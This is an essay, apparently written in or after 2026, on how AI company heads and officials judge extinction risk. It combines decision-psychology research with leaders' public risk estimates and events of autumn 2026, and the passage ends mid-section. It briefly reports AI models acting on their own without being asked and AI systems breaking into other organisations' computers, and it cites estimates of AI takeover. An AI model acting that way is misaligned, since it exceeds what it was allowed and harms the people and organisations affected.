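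In *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (1987), James March and Zur Shapira compared decision theory with how executives think about risk. They concluded that managers are "quite insensitive" to estimates of how likely each outcome is, and that their choices depend heavily on whichever performance targets they are focused on. Managers also distinguish sharply between gambling, where the odds are fixed, and risk taking, where they expect to improve the odds through skill or better information. In one survey, 73% of managers regarded risk as controllable.

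Shapira's later book *Risk Taking*, which draws on a survey of 700 managers, describes managers who would rather think through scenarios than estimate probabilities. They tend to care more about the size of a possible loss than about its likelihood. Since no loss is larger than extinction, that tendency alone should make a company head very cautious about it.

The belief in control may outweigh this caution. A company head who says there is a 10% chance of catastrophe may regard that as the risk before their engineers have finished working on it. They would then act on a much lower risk than the one they state, even if years without a disaster had never reassured them. Such executives are partly right, because safety work can change the odds of an AI catastrophe, unlike the odds of a lottery, but they would be wrong to count the improvement before anyone has achieved it.

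Targets could also affect how executives weigh the risk. A company head focused on a rival's release date may give little attention to an estimate of extinction risk, however high. This is an inference from ordinary business, where a bad outcome usually means losing money or a job.

Boldness in business may also be a poor guide to how someone treats other dangers. *Characteristics of Risk Taking Executives*, a study of more than 500 top executives, began with 13 measures of risk taking and could reduce them only to seven, which suggests that willingness to take risks is not a single trait. A founder who staked everything they owned on a start-up could still be careful with other people's lives.

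Private bankers and fund managers, who handle probabilities for a living, also depart from expected value as prospect theory predicts. In choices between gambles, they avoided risk when they stood to gain and sought it when they stood to lose. They gave losses more weight than equal gains, but the difference was smaller than in most laboratory studies. A substantial minority focused on the gains and largely ignored the losses.

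That minority matters more for AI than the average does, because one person who ignores losses could endanger everyone if they ran a leading company. Such a person would accept almost any risk of catastrophe for a large enough gain. Nobody knows how common such people are among AI executives. They may be drawn to starting companies in a field where most ventures fail, but investors and boards may remove some of them early on.

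### Members of parliament and an outbreak

Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel the same decisions as samples of citizens. One was a well-known problem that, in its standard form, describes a disease outbreak that will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme will save 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one in three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves nobody. Half the participants read a version that describes the same choice in terms of deaths, so the first programme means that 400 people will die.

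*Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”* gives the results for this task, which 154 politicians and 1,557 citizens completed, and for three other tasks with larger samples.

| Result | Politicians | Citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the gamble when the options counted lives saved | 41% | 36% |
| Chose the gamble when the options counted deaths | 80% | 71% |
| Voted to extend a loan programme that had lost money | 84% | 71% |
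| Chose whichever economic plan was current policy | 67% | 64% |
| Average sum that made them wait two years instead of taking $10 million in six months | $14.3 million | $14.6 million |

The change of wording moved politicians by 39 percentage points and citizens by 35, so holding office did not make people less susceptible to it. People who argue for building superintelligence quickly often use the wording that counts deaths. They say that everyone alive is certain to die without it and that launching it is a gamble that could save them. Most politicians accepted a gamble worded this way, although in the standard problem it fails two times out of three. However, they were choosing for strangers and might be more careful if failure would also kill them.

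The other tasks provide weaker evidence. Sheffer and colleagues conclude that politicians favour current policy more than citizens do, but the three-point difference is well within the margin of error. The loan programme task was meant to test whether people keep spending because of money already lost. The government had invested $500 million and recovered either $300 million or $450 million, and the department in charge wanted another $100 million. But the department projected that this would pay for itself and recover the whole shortfall, so anyone who believed the projection should have voted yes. Politicians were slightly less willing to continue after the larger loss (81%) than after the smaller one (86%), which isn't what one would expect if they were trying to recover lost money. Politicians may have trusted the department more than citizens did.

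In the last task, participants chose between money for a community centre in six months and a larger sum in two years. Politicians were no more short-sighted than citizens, and telling them that an election was near made no significant difference. Both groups were very impatient, wanting 43% more money to wait another 18 months. That implies a discount rate of about 27% a year. At that rate, a disaster ten years away counts for only an eleventh as much as the same disaster today. The rate is far above the 1% and 3% in Jones's and Bostrom's models, though few people would apply it to their own children's lives.

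It's not clear whether having to answer to voters makes politicians more careful. In *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*, Sheffer and Loewen gave a modified version of the disease problem to 440 local politicians in the United States. The wording again changed their choices. Reminding them that they answer to voters made them take more risks, but only under some conditions. In the three-country study, a similar reminder had no clear effect.

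These samples also include few people with real power over AI. Most members of parliament are not ministers. In Canada, the governing Conservatives held 54% of the seats in the House of Commons but made up only 22% of the Canadian politicians interviewed in the later round.

### Leaders and the public in 26 studies

In 2022 the political scientist Joshua Kertzer pooled experiments that researchers had run on both ordinary citizens and political elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. He compared how the two groups reacted in 162 cases from 26 studies and found a significant difference in only 19 (12%), according to *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022).

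This is weaker support than it looks for applying results from volunteers to people in power, because both groups also react alike when an experiment has no effect on anyone. Guntermann and Lenz removed cases that were not real tests of political decisions and combined similar ones. This left 90 comparisons, 21 of which showed a significant difference. Only 28 of the experimental changes had clearly affected the public, and elites and the public differed in 12 of those, or 43%. Choosing cases this way somewhat exaggerates the differences, because it favours those where chance made the effect on the public look large, but the 12% figure is probably still too low.

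For AI risk, the relevant comparisons are those that involve well-established psychological biases. By Guntermann and Lenz's count, elites differed from the public in five of these 24 comparisons and in 27 of the other 66, before any correction for the number of tests. So leaders seem to resemble the public more in their biases than in their reactions to political arguments, although studies with small samples can easily miss a real difference. Guntermann and Lenz cite an estimate that the average political science study has only an 11% chance of detecting an effect that exists.

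Elites and the public also made similar decisions in the control groups, where the experimenters had not tried to influence anyone (correlation 0.87). Some of this similarity may come from citizens following their leaders, since *Public and Expert Preferences in Survey Experiments in Foreign Policy* notes that the public often defers to experts on such questions.

Officials' general resemblance to the public is some reason to expect dread to affect how they judge risks. But the experts in *Rating the Risks* are a reason to doubt it, because their risk scores followed yearly deaths rather than dread. Large replications suggest that the identifiable victim effect is close to zero among the public. If so, leaders who resemble the public should barely show it either.

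Experiments that compare two groups of people would not work well on the heads of AI companies, because there are too few of them. Splitting the heads of the twelve companies with recent risk plans would put six in each group, and the experiment would usually miss even an effect as large as the politicians' 39-point swing. Each person would have to make many choices instead. *What policymakers want* (2026) uses a suitable design, in which policymakers choose which of two programmes to recommend when the evidence for them differs in several ways. If the options differed in death toll and probability instead, a few dozen choices could show how a particular executive trades one off against the other.

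### One in 100 or one in 100,000

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated, wrote in an appendix to its report that NASA's working engineers put the chance of such a loss at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. When the programme ended in 2011, it had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

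The 24 earlier flights without a loss were only weak evidence for the managers' estimate, because even if the engineers were right, there was a 79% chance that all 24 would be safe.

This was a mistake about the probability itself, which is different from giving a known probability too little weight. A manager who believed the risk was 1 in 100,000 could have weighed it correctly and still approved the launch. Feynman suggested that managers might have wanted to reassure the government so that it would keep paying, or might have sincerely believed their number, which he thought would mean an almost incredible lack of communication with their engineers.

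AI leaders who publicly put the risk at 10% or more are not repeating the mistake of NASA's managers, who gave the public a reassuringly tiny number. *Challenger* is more relevant to company heads and officials who put the risk far below what their own technical staff believe. People also remember *Challenger* because the managers were wrong, and nobody has a comparable list of launches where worried engineers were too pessimistic. Unlike NASA's managers, who stayed on the ground, AI executives would be in danger themselves, which gives them a personal reason to check the number.

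### What Congress paid to stop asteroids

Asteroid defence shows how a government handles a risk that could kill everyone and whose odds are well studied. In 2005 the US Congress told NASA to find at least 90% of near-Earth objects 140 metres or more across by 2020, but at first provided little money for it. Serious work on deflecting asteroids began in 2015, and in 2022 a NASA spacecraft changed the path of a harmless one.

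Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a comment on Jones's paper about AI safety spending, works out what value of an American life would justify the sum that the United States spent. The calculation goes as follows:

- An asteroid that might end civilisation has about a 1 in 700,000 chance of hitting the Earth each year.
- One that could destroy a city has about a 1 in 20,000 chance, and a 2% chance of landing in the United States if it hits.
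- Together these give a yearly risk to the country of about 2.4 in a million.
- If NASA's work halved that risk, it removed about 12 in a million over ten years.
- For 340 million Americans, that is roughly 4,100 expected deaths avoided.
- The work cost at most about $3 billion, or about $0.75 million for each death avoided.

Chevalier uses Jones's benchmark of $7.5 million per life, so the United States spent as if its citizens' lives were worth a tenth of the usual amount. Chevalier says it is a guess that the risk was halved, and assumes that every dollar was equally effective. If the first dollars reduced the risk most, or if the deflection test went better than NASA had expected, the implied value of a life would be higher.

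The calculation also treats the destruction of one city as if it killed the whole country. If only the larger asteroids are counted, the work avoided about 2,400 expected deaths, and the implied value of a life rises to $1.2 million. If such an asteroid killed half of all Americans instead of everyone, the value would be $2.5 million, a third of the benchmark. Other corrections lower the value, because the ability to deflect asteroids will last longer than ten years and also protects people outside the United States. Counting all eight billion people, and still assuming that a large asteroid kills everyone, gives an implied value of only about $50,000.

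Chevalier offers several possible explanations for the low spending. Americans may believe that extinction would be less bad than the sum of the deaths it would involve. Or they may care a great deal about extinction but find low probabilities hard to understand, and so put little pressure on politicians to spend more. Lack of support for asteroid defence is an unlikely reason, since 60% of Americans surveyed in 2023 thought it should be a top priority for NASA, and only 9% thought NASA should not do it.

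Countries may also free-ride, leaving others to pay for protection that benefits everyone. This could explain why most countries spend almost nothing, but it is less convincing for the United States. The calculation counts only American lives, so the United States should have spent more even if it cared about nobody else. It also had little prospect of leaving the job to others, since Europe spends about half as much per person and the rest of the world contributes almost nothing.

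Scope insensitivity would produce the same low spending as a real belief that extinction matters less. The federal officials' response to a simple calculator suggests that at least some of this undervaluing would disappear if someone presented the numbers differently. But the United States spent about $300 million on planetary defence in 2025, far more than the risk to American cities alone would justify. Suppose a typical asteroid strike on an American city would kill a million people. Halving that risk would save half a life a year on average, worth about $5 million if a statistical life is valued at $10 million. Congress must have given some weight to a much larger loss of life, or to scientific discovery and national prestige.

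Free riding is likely to be a bigger problem for AI than for asteroids, because a country that ignores the danger from AI may gain a great deal before anything goes wrong, while no country gets richer by letting an asteroid approach. Chevalier warns that if the United States accepted costly limits on its own AI development, other countries might respond by taking more risk. Voters would also find it harder to tell whether their government was spending enough on AI risk, because nobody can predict it the way astronomers calculate an asteroid's path. When Chevalier wrote in September 2025, the President and Congress had maintained planetary defence spending in the 2026 budgets and cut spending on AI risk.

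## What AI executives and officials have said and done

The evidence on the heads of AI companies comes from their public statements and conduct rather than from experiments. On 30 May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists executives from Microsoft and Google among the signatories, and notes that no leader of Meta had signed. The statement gives no probability or date, so a person could have honestly signed it whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%.

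### What the numbers cover

Several leaders have also given numerical estimates of the risk. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* collects those of Elon Musk, Amodei, Geoffrey Hinton and Evan Hubinger. *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'* (Hong, 2026) quotes Jensen Huang's. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) and *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* (Wilkins, 2026) both quote the estimate Paul Christiano gave at a lecture series in Toronto.

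| Speaker | Date | Estimate | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, owner of xAI | before September 2026 | up to 20% | AI catastrophe | none given |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none given |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | August 2026 | 10% to 20% | human extinction | none given |
| Evan Hubinger, safety researcher at Anthropic | September 2026 | over 10% | human extinction | ten years |
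| Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia | September 2026 | 0% | the end of the world | to 2030 |
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI board member | November 2026 | about 50% | AI takes over, if companies build it as fast as they can | three years |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | about 20% | AI that pursues the wrong goals leaves people dead, enslaved or unable to live normally | one year |

Huang's figure covers the period to 2030 and Hubinger's the decade to 2036, so the gap of at least ten points between them is not a direct comparison. If the risk is the same every year, 10% over the decade comes to about 4% by the end of 2030, so the two differ by about four points over Huang's period. Huang picked 2030 because he was answering predictions of a catastrophe by that year. He had gone further in July 2026, when he told Axios (2026) that talk of the end of humanity was "complete nonsense",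 without limiting the claim to any period.

Amodei's 25% is his estimate of the chance that things go very badly, which differs from his own chance of dying because most people could survive such an outcome. Even if it were his chance of dying, it would equal the highest risk that a very rich person should accept in Jones's model in exchange for halving the death rate (with gamma at 2). So the figure alone doesn't show that Amodei is biased.

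Christiano's 50% risk is harder to defend on selfish grounds. At a discount rate of 3%, even the hope of living 1,400 years justifies a risk of at most 44%. But his estimate is for an AI takeover, in which he thinks it "reasonably likely many people would die", and it assumes that companies build as fast as possible. He hopes governments will prevent that. He also told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that without a slowdown there is a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year. This estimate doesn't cover whether the AI would do so.

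Christiano's most quoted remark, reported by Gibbs (2026) in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, is that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of his audience. The remark includes no probability or deadline, although Wilkins adds that this would happen within months. It is less extreme than it sounds, because anyone who puts their lifetime risk from AI above 20% should agree with it. Cancer, the leading cause of death in Canada, accounts for about a quarter of deaths there. If a listener had a 20% chance of dying from AI before anything else could kill them, their chance of dying from cancer would be a quarter of the remaining 80%, which is also 20%.

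Unusually, he described the risk to humanity as a risk to the people in the room. Leaders who speak of "the risk of extinction" leave their listeners to infer that it includes them.

Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that anybody who estimates the probability of an AI catastrophe is giving a "gut feeling", according to Axios. A leader who raises their estimate from 10% to 20% may therefore not have learned anything new.

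### How Altman, Musk and Huang have talked over the years

Altman made his most alarming statements about AI before he had an AI product to sell. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That June he said that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. He signed the extinction statement in 2023, yet by that November he was saying he didn't think everyone would go extinct. In a September 2024 blog post, he named changes in the job market as the only specific downside of AI. Obsolete's December 2024 essay *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, the source of these quotations, argues that pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators made both Altman and Amodei sound more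 cheerful.

Altman may also have changed his mind. ChatGPT had by then reached a very large public without a catastrophe, which may have made him less worried about the danger. If so, his concern should have returned when something went wrong, and it did. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had acted on their own in ways nobody had asked for. By September, Altman was telling Axios that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". But the public was also becoming frightened then, so a chief executive who only wanted to please people would have changed his tone at about the same time.

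In an interview on 11 September, Altman said that no gamble with humanity is OK and that he would defy his investors if he had to pause or stop, according to Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*. Taken literally, this is a risk cutoff of zero, and anyone with that cutoff should stop when the risk is unknown, but OpenAI did not stop. Altman may have meant only that he would stop if he became convinced that AI couldn't be made safe, which leaves open how much risk he would accept while unsure. He may also think that it would be no safer for OpenAI to stop alone.

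Musk has been more candid about his own motives. In July 2025, while presenting xAI's Grok 4 model, he said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, and that even if it weren't, he would at least like to be alive to see it happen. Neither Jones nor Bostrom includes the gain of witnessing it in his model. Someone who wants to witness the arrival of superintelligence has a reason to want it within their lifetime, even if the outcome is bad. One remark at a product launch is weak evidence, but it suggests that fear of dying isn't such a person's only motive.

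Huang comes closest to the calm executive that research on dread would lead one to expect. In a 2023 magazine profile that Obsolete quotes, he compared AI to a microwave oven and said he had never worried about it: "I know how it works, so there's nothing there." People feel little dread of familiar appliances, and Huang seems to see AI as one of them. But Dina (2026) points out, in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, that a few weeks before he gave the figure of 0%, Huang said companies should pause or pace their work if they felt it was out of control. He also calls safety concerns legitimate, but regards safety as a job for engineers working under existing law.

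Control does not explain very well why Huang seems calmer in public than Amodei, Altman and Musk. Huang supplies the chips, while the other three run companies that build the models and can delay a release. If control reduces dread, those three should be calmer than Huang.

### A resignation two months before the shares

On 8 September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, responded with his estimate of over 10% and said that the company was "trying its best". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*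 (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger also said that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence.

Coxon left after four months, and Anthropic employees have to stay for six months before they own any of their shares. He told *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. Nobody has reported what his shares would have been worth, but it may have been a lot, since many of his colleagues became millionaires when the company went public in November.

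This is the clearest case of anyone in the industry giving up money to give a warning. A selfish engineer who was not yet rich would have waited two months before resigning, or said nothing. Other researchers have left AI companies over safety, but after years of work and presumably with their shares. Coxon still owns equity in OpenAI, so he may not have needed the money, and thousands of others stayed. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he worried that it would have to, since people under pressure to race "have to cut corners".

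### Slowing down together or not at all

Four days after the resignation, Amodei said the industry needed to slow down. He warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards (Veiga, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, 2026). Altman and Musk quickly agreed (CNA, *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*, 2026).

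The heads of three competing companies have asked for a slowdown, though each could begin one on his own. One should expect this from people in the position of the ten company heads described earlier, even if they are completely selfish.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October as accepting outside evaluators inside the firm but otherwise refusing to slow down unless the whole industry does. The company's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Coxon accused the company of racing towards something close to this. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, the company also concedes in the prospectus that models may improve faster than it can develop safety measures for them.

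Leaders have taken some precautions. Anthropic put stronger safeguards in its latest models to restrict biological research that could help someone make a weapon. Altman postponed OpenAI's stock market flotation until 2027, calling it "ill-timed" given the safety concerns. The delay could help because a private company is under less pressure from shareholders, although OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons for it. Neither step delays a more capable model. Google DeepMind, whose head signed the 2023 statement, released on 18 November what the testing firm Artificial Analysis counted as its fourth model in seven weeks.

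In March 2023, Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models. Kayser-Bril (2026) notes in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that none of them observed it. Musk announced xAI in July 2023.

Wilkins makes a similar complaint about Christiano, asking why someone who believes all this isn't "ripping the wires out of the walls". Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, and said at the time that the industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to make the risk acceptable. The complaint is weaker in his case because a director can vote to delay a release, and a critic outside the company can't. It isn't yet clear whether his presence will slow anything down.

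### The alarm of September 2026

Coxon's post had more than 110 million views within days, although nobody had died and the estimates it made famous had been public for years. Axios describes people discovering that AI researchers routinely debate the odds of extinction. The research on dread offers a reasonable explanation. As with the accident at Three Mile Island, people may have been reacting to what the event seemed to reveal, in this case that the people building AI were afraid of it. AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers that summer, which was arguably better evidence of danger, but the public seems to have reacted more strongly to a frightened insider.

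Polls found widespread concern, but they don't measure how much of it Coxon caused. In a Quinnipiac poll that September, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety cited a poll in which 61% believed AI threatened humanity's future. The questions differ too much for the results to show a change, and Americans were becoming more negative about AI because of jobs, electricity bills and data centres before extinction came up.

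Officials reacted in opposite ways. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, invited other senators to a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". President Trump phoned Huang, who was on stage at a conference, and called the fear of AI a hoax. He rejected calls for more regulation, saying that existing law was enough. On 19 September he announced an "AI Force" and an AI "czar" without naming anyone or giving a date. He also wrote, "Whoever wins AI, WINS". *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) reports that Chinese authorities also dismissed the warnings as fearmongering.

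The prediction that officials would ignore the danger for years and then overreact to one vivid event did badly in its first two weeks. Trump seems to have been thinking about China, and a leader who sees second place as a certain loss has little reason to heed a warning about an uncertain one. By 29 September, however, only three weeks after the "hoax" remark, he had signed a set of voluntary commitments with AI companies. These commitments may not burden the companies much.

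Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, took until 30 November, twelve weeks after the resignation, to call on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He also warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. His emphasis on control would be expected from someone who dreads the technology, since uncontrollability is a central part of dread, but equally from someone who had read the experts' warnings and believed them. The timing doesn't show which explanation is right, because a politician responding to voters would also have acted that autumn.

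An international agreement is a sensible aim for a country that can't reduce the risk much alone. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British law, so British companies face no new duties until other governments agree. A minister could have given the same speech out of worry about free riding or to look active without doing much.

### The charge that fear is marketing

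Many people heard Hubinger's warning as advertising because it came weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares. Huang has made several versions of this charge. In September he told a Goldman Sachs conference that the cybersecurity industry was about to launch products, and asked, "And what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" (Axios, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, 2026). He had earlier suggested that some companies wanted regulations that would favour them. He later told CBS that those spreading fear "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", but that he didn't know their motives.

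Kayser-Bril, who works for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, makes a more careful argument. Tobacco companies used to defend themselves by saying that the evidence of harm was too weak, but he argues that AI companies talk about enormous future harms, which makes present ones such as discrimination and deepfakes look small. As evidence he notes that an American government document from 2016 and a European one from 2021 don't mention the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In September 2023 the president of the European Commission repeated the wording of the extinction statement and praised voluntary rules, and a few months later she pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act. The timing fits his argument, but ChatGPT also appeared between 2021 and 2023, which gave officials a more innocent reason to take powerful AI seriously.

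The main reply to the claim that talk of extinction is good for business is that more technology bosses would then be expected to engage in it, whereas most play down the risk. Obsolete reviewed public statements made up to the end of 2024 by the heads of the world's most valuable technology companies and found that only Musk had said explicitly that AI could end humanity. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, Jeff Bezos of Amazon had called it overhyped, and the head of Apple had avoided the question.

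That reply assumes they all have the same interests. A company with a leading model that it keeps private may gain from strict rules, because smaller rivals would struggle to comply. A company that gives its models away, or sells chips to everyone, gains from no rules. Martindale finds roughly this division, with the leading Western developers in favour of outside oversight and supporters of freely downloadable models much less keen. Self-interest can therefore explain the scoffing about as well as the warnings, and it applies to Huang as much as to Amodei. Erik Gordon, a business professor whom Axios interviewed, thinks Huang is "talking his own book" and is also a genuine optimist.

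Some of the evidence is hard to explain as marketing. Altman gave his starkest warnings in 2015, when he had no AI product. Coxon gave up the shares that his warning was supposedly inflating. If Anthropic were using fear to sell shares, its prospectus would be the obvious place to do it. The prospectus has more than 90 pages on risks, but Mowshowitz complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. The warning isn't good evidence of sincerity either, because companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

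A warning can also be sincere and profitable. An employee of one leading AI company told Obsolete, after discussions with "basically everyone relevant", that the founders' concern was usually genuine. This is one anonymous person's judgement of their colleagues, but it is at least based on private conversations rather than statements to customers.

### The predictions against the record

| Prediction | What it expects | What happened | Best rival explanation |
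|---|---|---|---|
| Low dread | People who control AI and profit from it are calmer than the public | True of Huang; Amodei, Altman and Musk publicly asked for a slowdown | Sincere estimates: Huang thinks the risk is tiny and the others do not |
| Scope insensitivity | Leaders treat extinction much like a smaller disaster | Amodei, Musk and Christiano gave single figures that may mix extinction with lesser outcomes | Nobody can yet say which outcome is likelier |
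| Rounding to zero | Leaders call a small risk zero, or act on a lower figure than they state | Huang said 0%; companies whose leaders said 10% to 25% kept building | Competition: each leader expects rivals to build anyway |
| Identified victims | Little alarm until AI harms a person with a name | Over 110 million views for a warning that named no victim | Readers saw themselves and their families as the victims |
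| Private gain | People with the most to gain go ahead | Anthropic went public ten weeks after Amodei asked for a slowdown; Coxon gave up his shares | A belief that a safer builder should lead |

The prediction about identified victims did worst, which isn't surprising because that effect has replicated poorly. The prediction about private gain fit executives best, but rival explanations fit about as well. A leader would warn the public, ask for a joint slowdown and keep building in the meantime whether they wanted the money, feared being overtaken or thought their own company was the safest builder.

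The belief that a safer company should build superintelligence has some merit, because if somebody is going to build it, it matters who does, and Anthropic has a reputation for being more cautious than its competitors. The belief is also very convenient for a company that wants to stay ahead. Coxon said there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and about China, which people could use to justify continuing. This is the closest thing to inside evidence that AI developers exaggerate how bad their rivals are. A leader who cared only about safety should be willing to fall behind a more careful rival, but no leader has yet had to show that willingness.

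Huang's 0% is weak evidence of rounding, because people say "zero chance" on television about many things they consider very unlikely. To tell rounding from emphasis, one would need to know whether he would pay anything to remove the risk. The evidence for scope insensitivity is even weaker. A person who cares eight thousand times more about extinction than about a million deaths might still give a single figure for "doom" if an interviewer asked for one.

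### What public words reveal about private belief

A public estimate is informative only if people who believe it are more likely to give it than people who don't. By 2026, the head of an AI company who privately put the risk at 1% had reasons to say 10%, such as sounding responsible or supporting rules that would burden competitors. One who privately put it at 40% also had reasons to say 10%, because employees, investors and prosecutors might react badly to the higher number. A public estimate of 10% is therefore weak evidence of what the speaker believes. Statements and acts that harm the person responsible for them are better evidence, so Coxon's resignation is more informative about Coxon than the 2023 statement is about the people who signed it.

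Even a flippant statement can show that a leader knew of the danger. If anyone survived an AI catastrophe, Altman, Amodei and Musk could not claim that the possibility had never occurred to them.

Reports of private conversations only sometimes match the public record. Zuckerberg has been dismissive of the risk in both. According to a book that Obsolete cites, he invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm. Several people have reported that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, thinks AI could kill everyone and doesn't much mind, since he regards superintelligent machines as "just the next step in evolution". These accounts are second-hand, and Page may have been provoking his listeners. But someone who held that view could accept the risk without underrating its probability,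 neglecting the number of deaths or protecting a fortune, and the view couldn't be inferred from a stated p(doom) or a release schedule.

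## Rules on how the risk is put before decision makers

A clearer briefing might help a leader who treats a 1% risk as zero, who feels that extinction is hardly worse than a smaller disaster, or who decides how much risk is acceptable only after seeing the estimate, though each of these errors needs a different correction. It would not sway someone who thinks AI could kill everyone and doesn't mind, or someone who knowingly trades other people's lives for a fortune.

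### One trip or 40,000

In the 1970s few American motorists wore seat belts, although most knew that belts save lives. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (1978), suggested that drivers were thinking about one trip at a time. Only about one trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident, and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury, so each safe trip reinforced the habit of driving without a belt. But the average American made about 800 car trips a year, or 40,000 over 50 years, which together carried a 1% chance of death and a 33% chance of at least one disabling injury.

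The three psychologists tested 79 people, mostly students. They gave 41 of them the single-trip odds and the rest the 40,000-trip odds. Four of the 41 (10%) thought the information would change how often they wore a seat belt. In the other group, 39% expected to wear one more often. Support for a law requiring seat belts or air bags was 54% in the single-trip group and 78% in the 40,000-trip group.

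People who read the single-trip odds also read that seat belts were "just not necessary", while the others read that they were "quite important", so some participants may have been agreeing with the advice rather than responding to the odds. Nobody checked whether they later wore seat belts. Slovic and colleagues also report that people in their laboratory experiments bought more insurance against rare threats when they considered a longer period, which makes it more likely that the odds themselves had some effect.

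A board that approves an AI company's releases one at a time is in much the same position as the driver. A constant risk of 1% a year is about 1 in 36,000 a day, 9.6% over a decade and 33% over 40 years. A director who would ignore the daily figure might not ignore the one for the decade, even though both describe the same risk.

Stating the risk over a decade instead of a year should help people who round small risks to zero, but it could make others less careful. On Tversky and Kahneman's curve for losses, a 1% risk has a decision weight of 4% and a 10% risk has a weight of 17%. Someone who follows the curve would therefore spend more than twice as much over ten years if they paid for safety every year than if they paid once for the whole decade. Spending less isn't necessarily bad, since the yearly payments were too high for the risk. In the insurance experiments, some people paid nothing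 and others paid far too much, and a figure for the decade should bring the two groups closer together.

An honest briefing would also include the total burden of the precaution over the same period. If buckling up takes five seconds, doing it for 40,000 trips takes about 56 hours, which is still worth it to avoid a 1% chance of death. A board would similarly need to see what the company would lose from ten years of slower releases. The board could fairly object that the ten-year risk figure includes releases it has not yet approved and may make safer. Advisers could answer this by giving both the risk that this release adds and the total risk if every planned release added as much.

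### Two options on one page

The psychologist Christopher Hsee studied why people's preferences change when they see two options together. In one experiment in *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996), people priced two second-hand music dictionaries, one in perfect condition with 10,000 entries and one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for the perfect copy ($24, against $20 for the torn one). People who saw both offered more for the larger one ($27 against $19). Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anybody can see that a torn cover is bad. Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein later reviewed many studies that found similar reversals.

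The number of lives a charity saves seems hard to judge in isolation. In experiments in *The evaluability bias in charitable giving*, people who saw a single charity gave more if its administrative costs were low, however many lives it saved per dollar. When they saw two charities together, they gave according to lives saved. This fits Toma and Bell's finding that federal officials valued programmes more accurately when they saw two versions side by side.

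A board choosing between two safety measures might therefore see them like this. The numbers are invented.

| | Measure A | Measure B |
|---|---|---|
| What it helps prevent | an accident that kills a million people | human extinction |
| Chance over ten years without it | 2% | 1% |
| Chance over ten years with it | 1% | 0.9% |
| Share of the danger removed | half | a tenth |
| Lives saved on average | 10,000 | 8 million |
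| Lives saved compared with A | 1 | 800 times as many |

Measure A sounds better when the measures are described separately, because it halves a danger. The last row is there because people comparing options often notice which is larger but not by how much.

Comparing options draws attention to whatever differs between them, which may not be the number of deaths. *The Closing-the-Gap Effect* reports an experiment with 287 people in which donors who saw two charities together gave 65% of their money to the one farther from its fundraising goal. Donors who saw only one charity gave about the same amount whichever one they saw. The people who choose the options and the rows of the table therefore have considerable influence. A company head who wants to release a model in March could present that plan beside a reckless plan to release it in January, to make March look cautious. Requiring every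 comparison to include a substantial delay would make this harder.

### A limit fixed in advance

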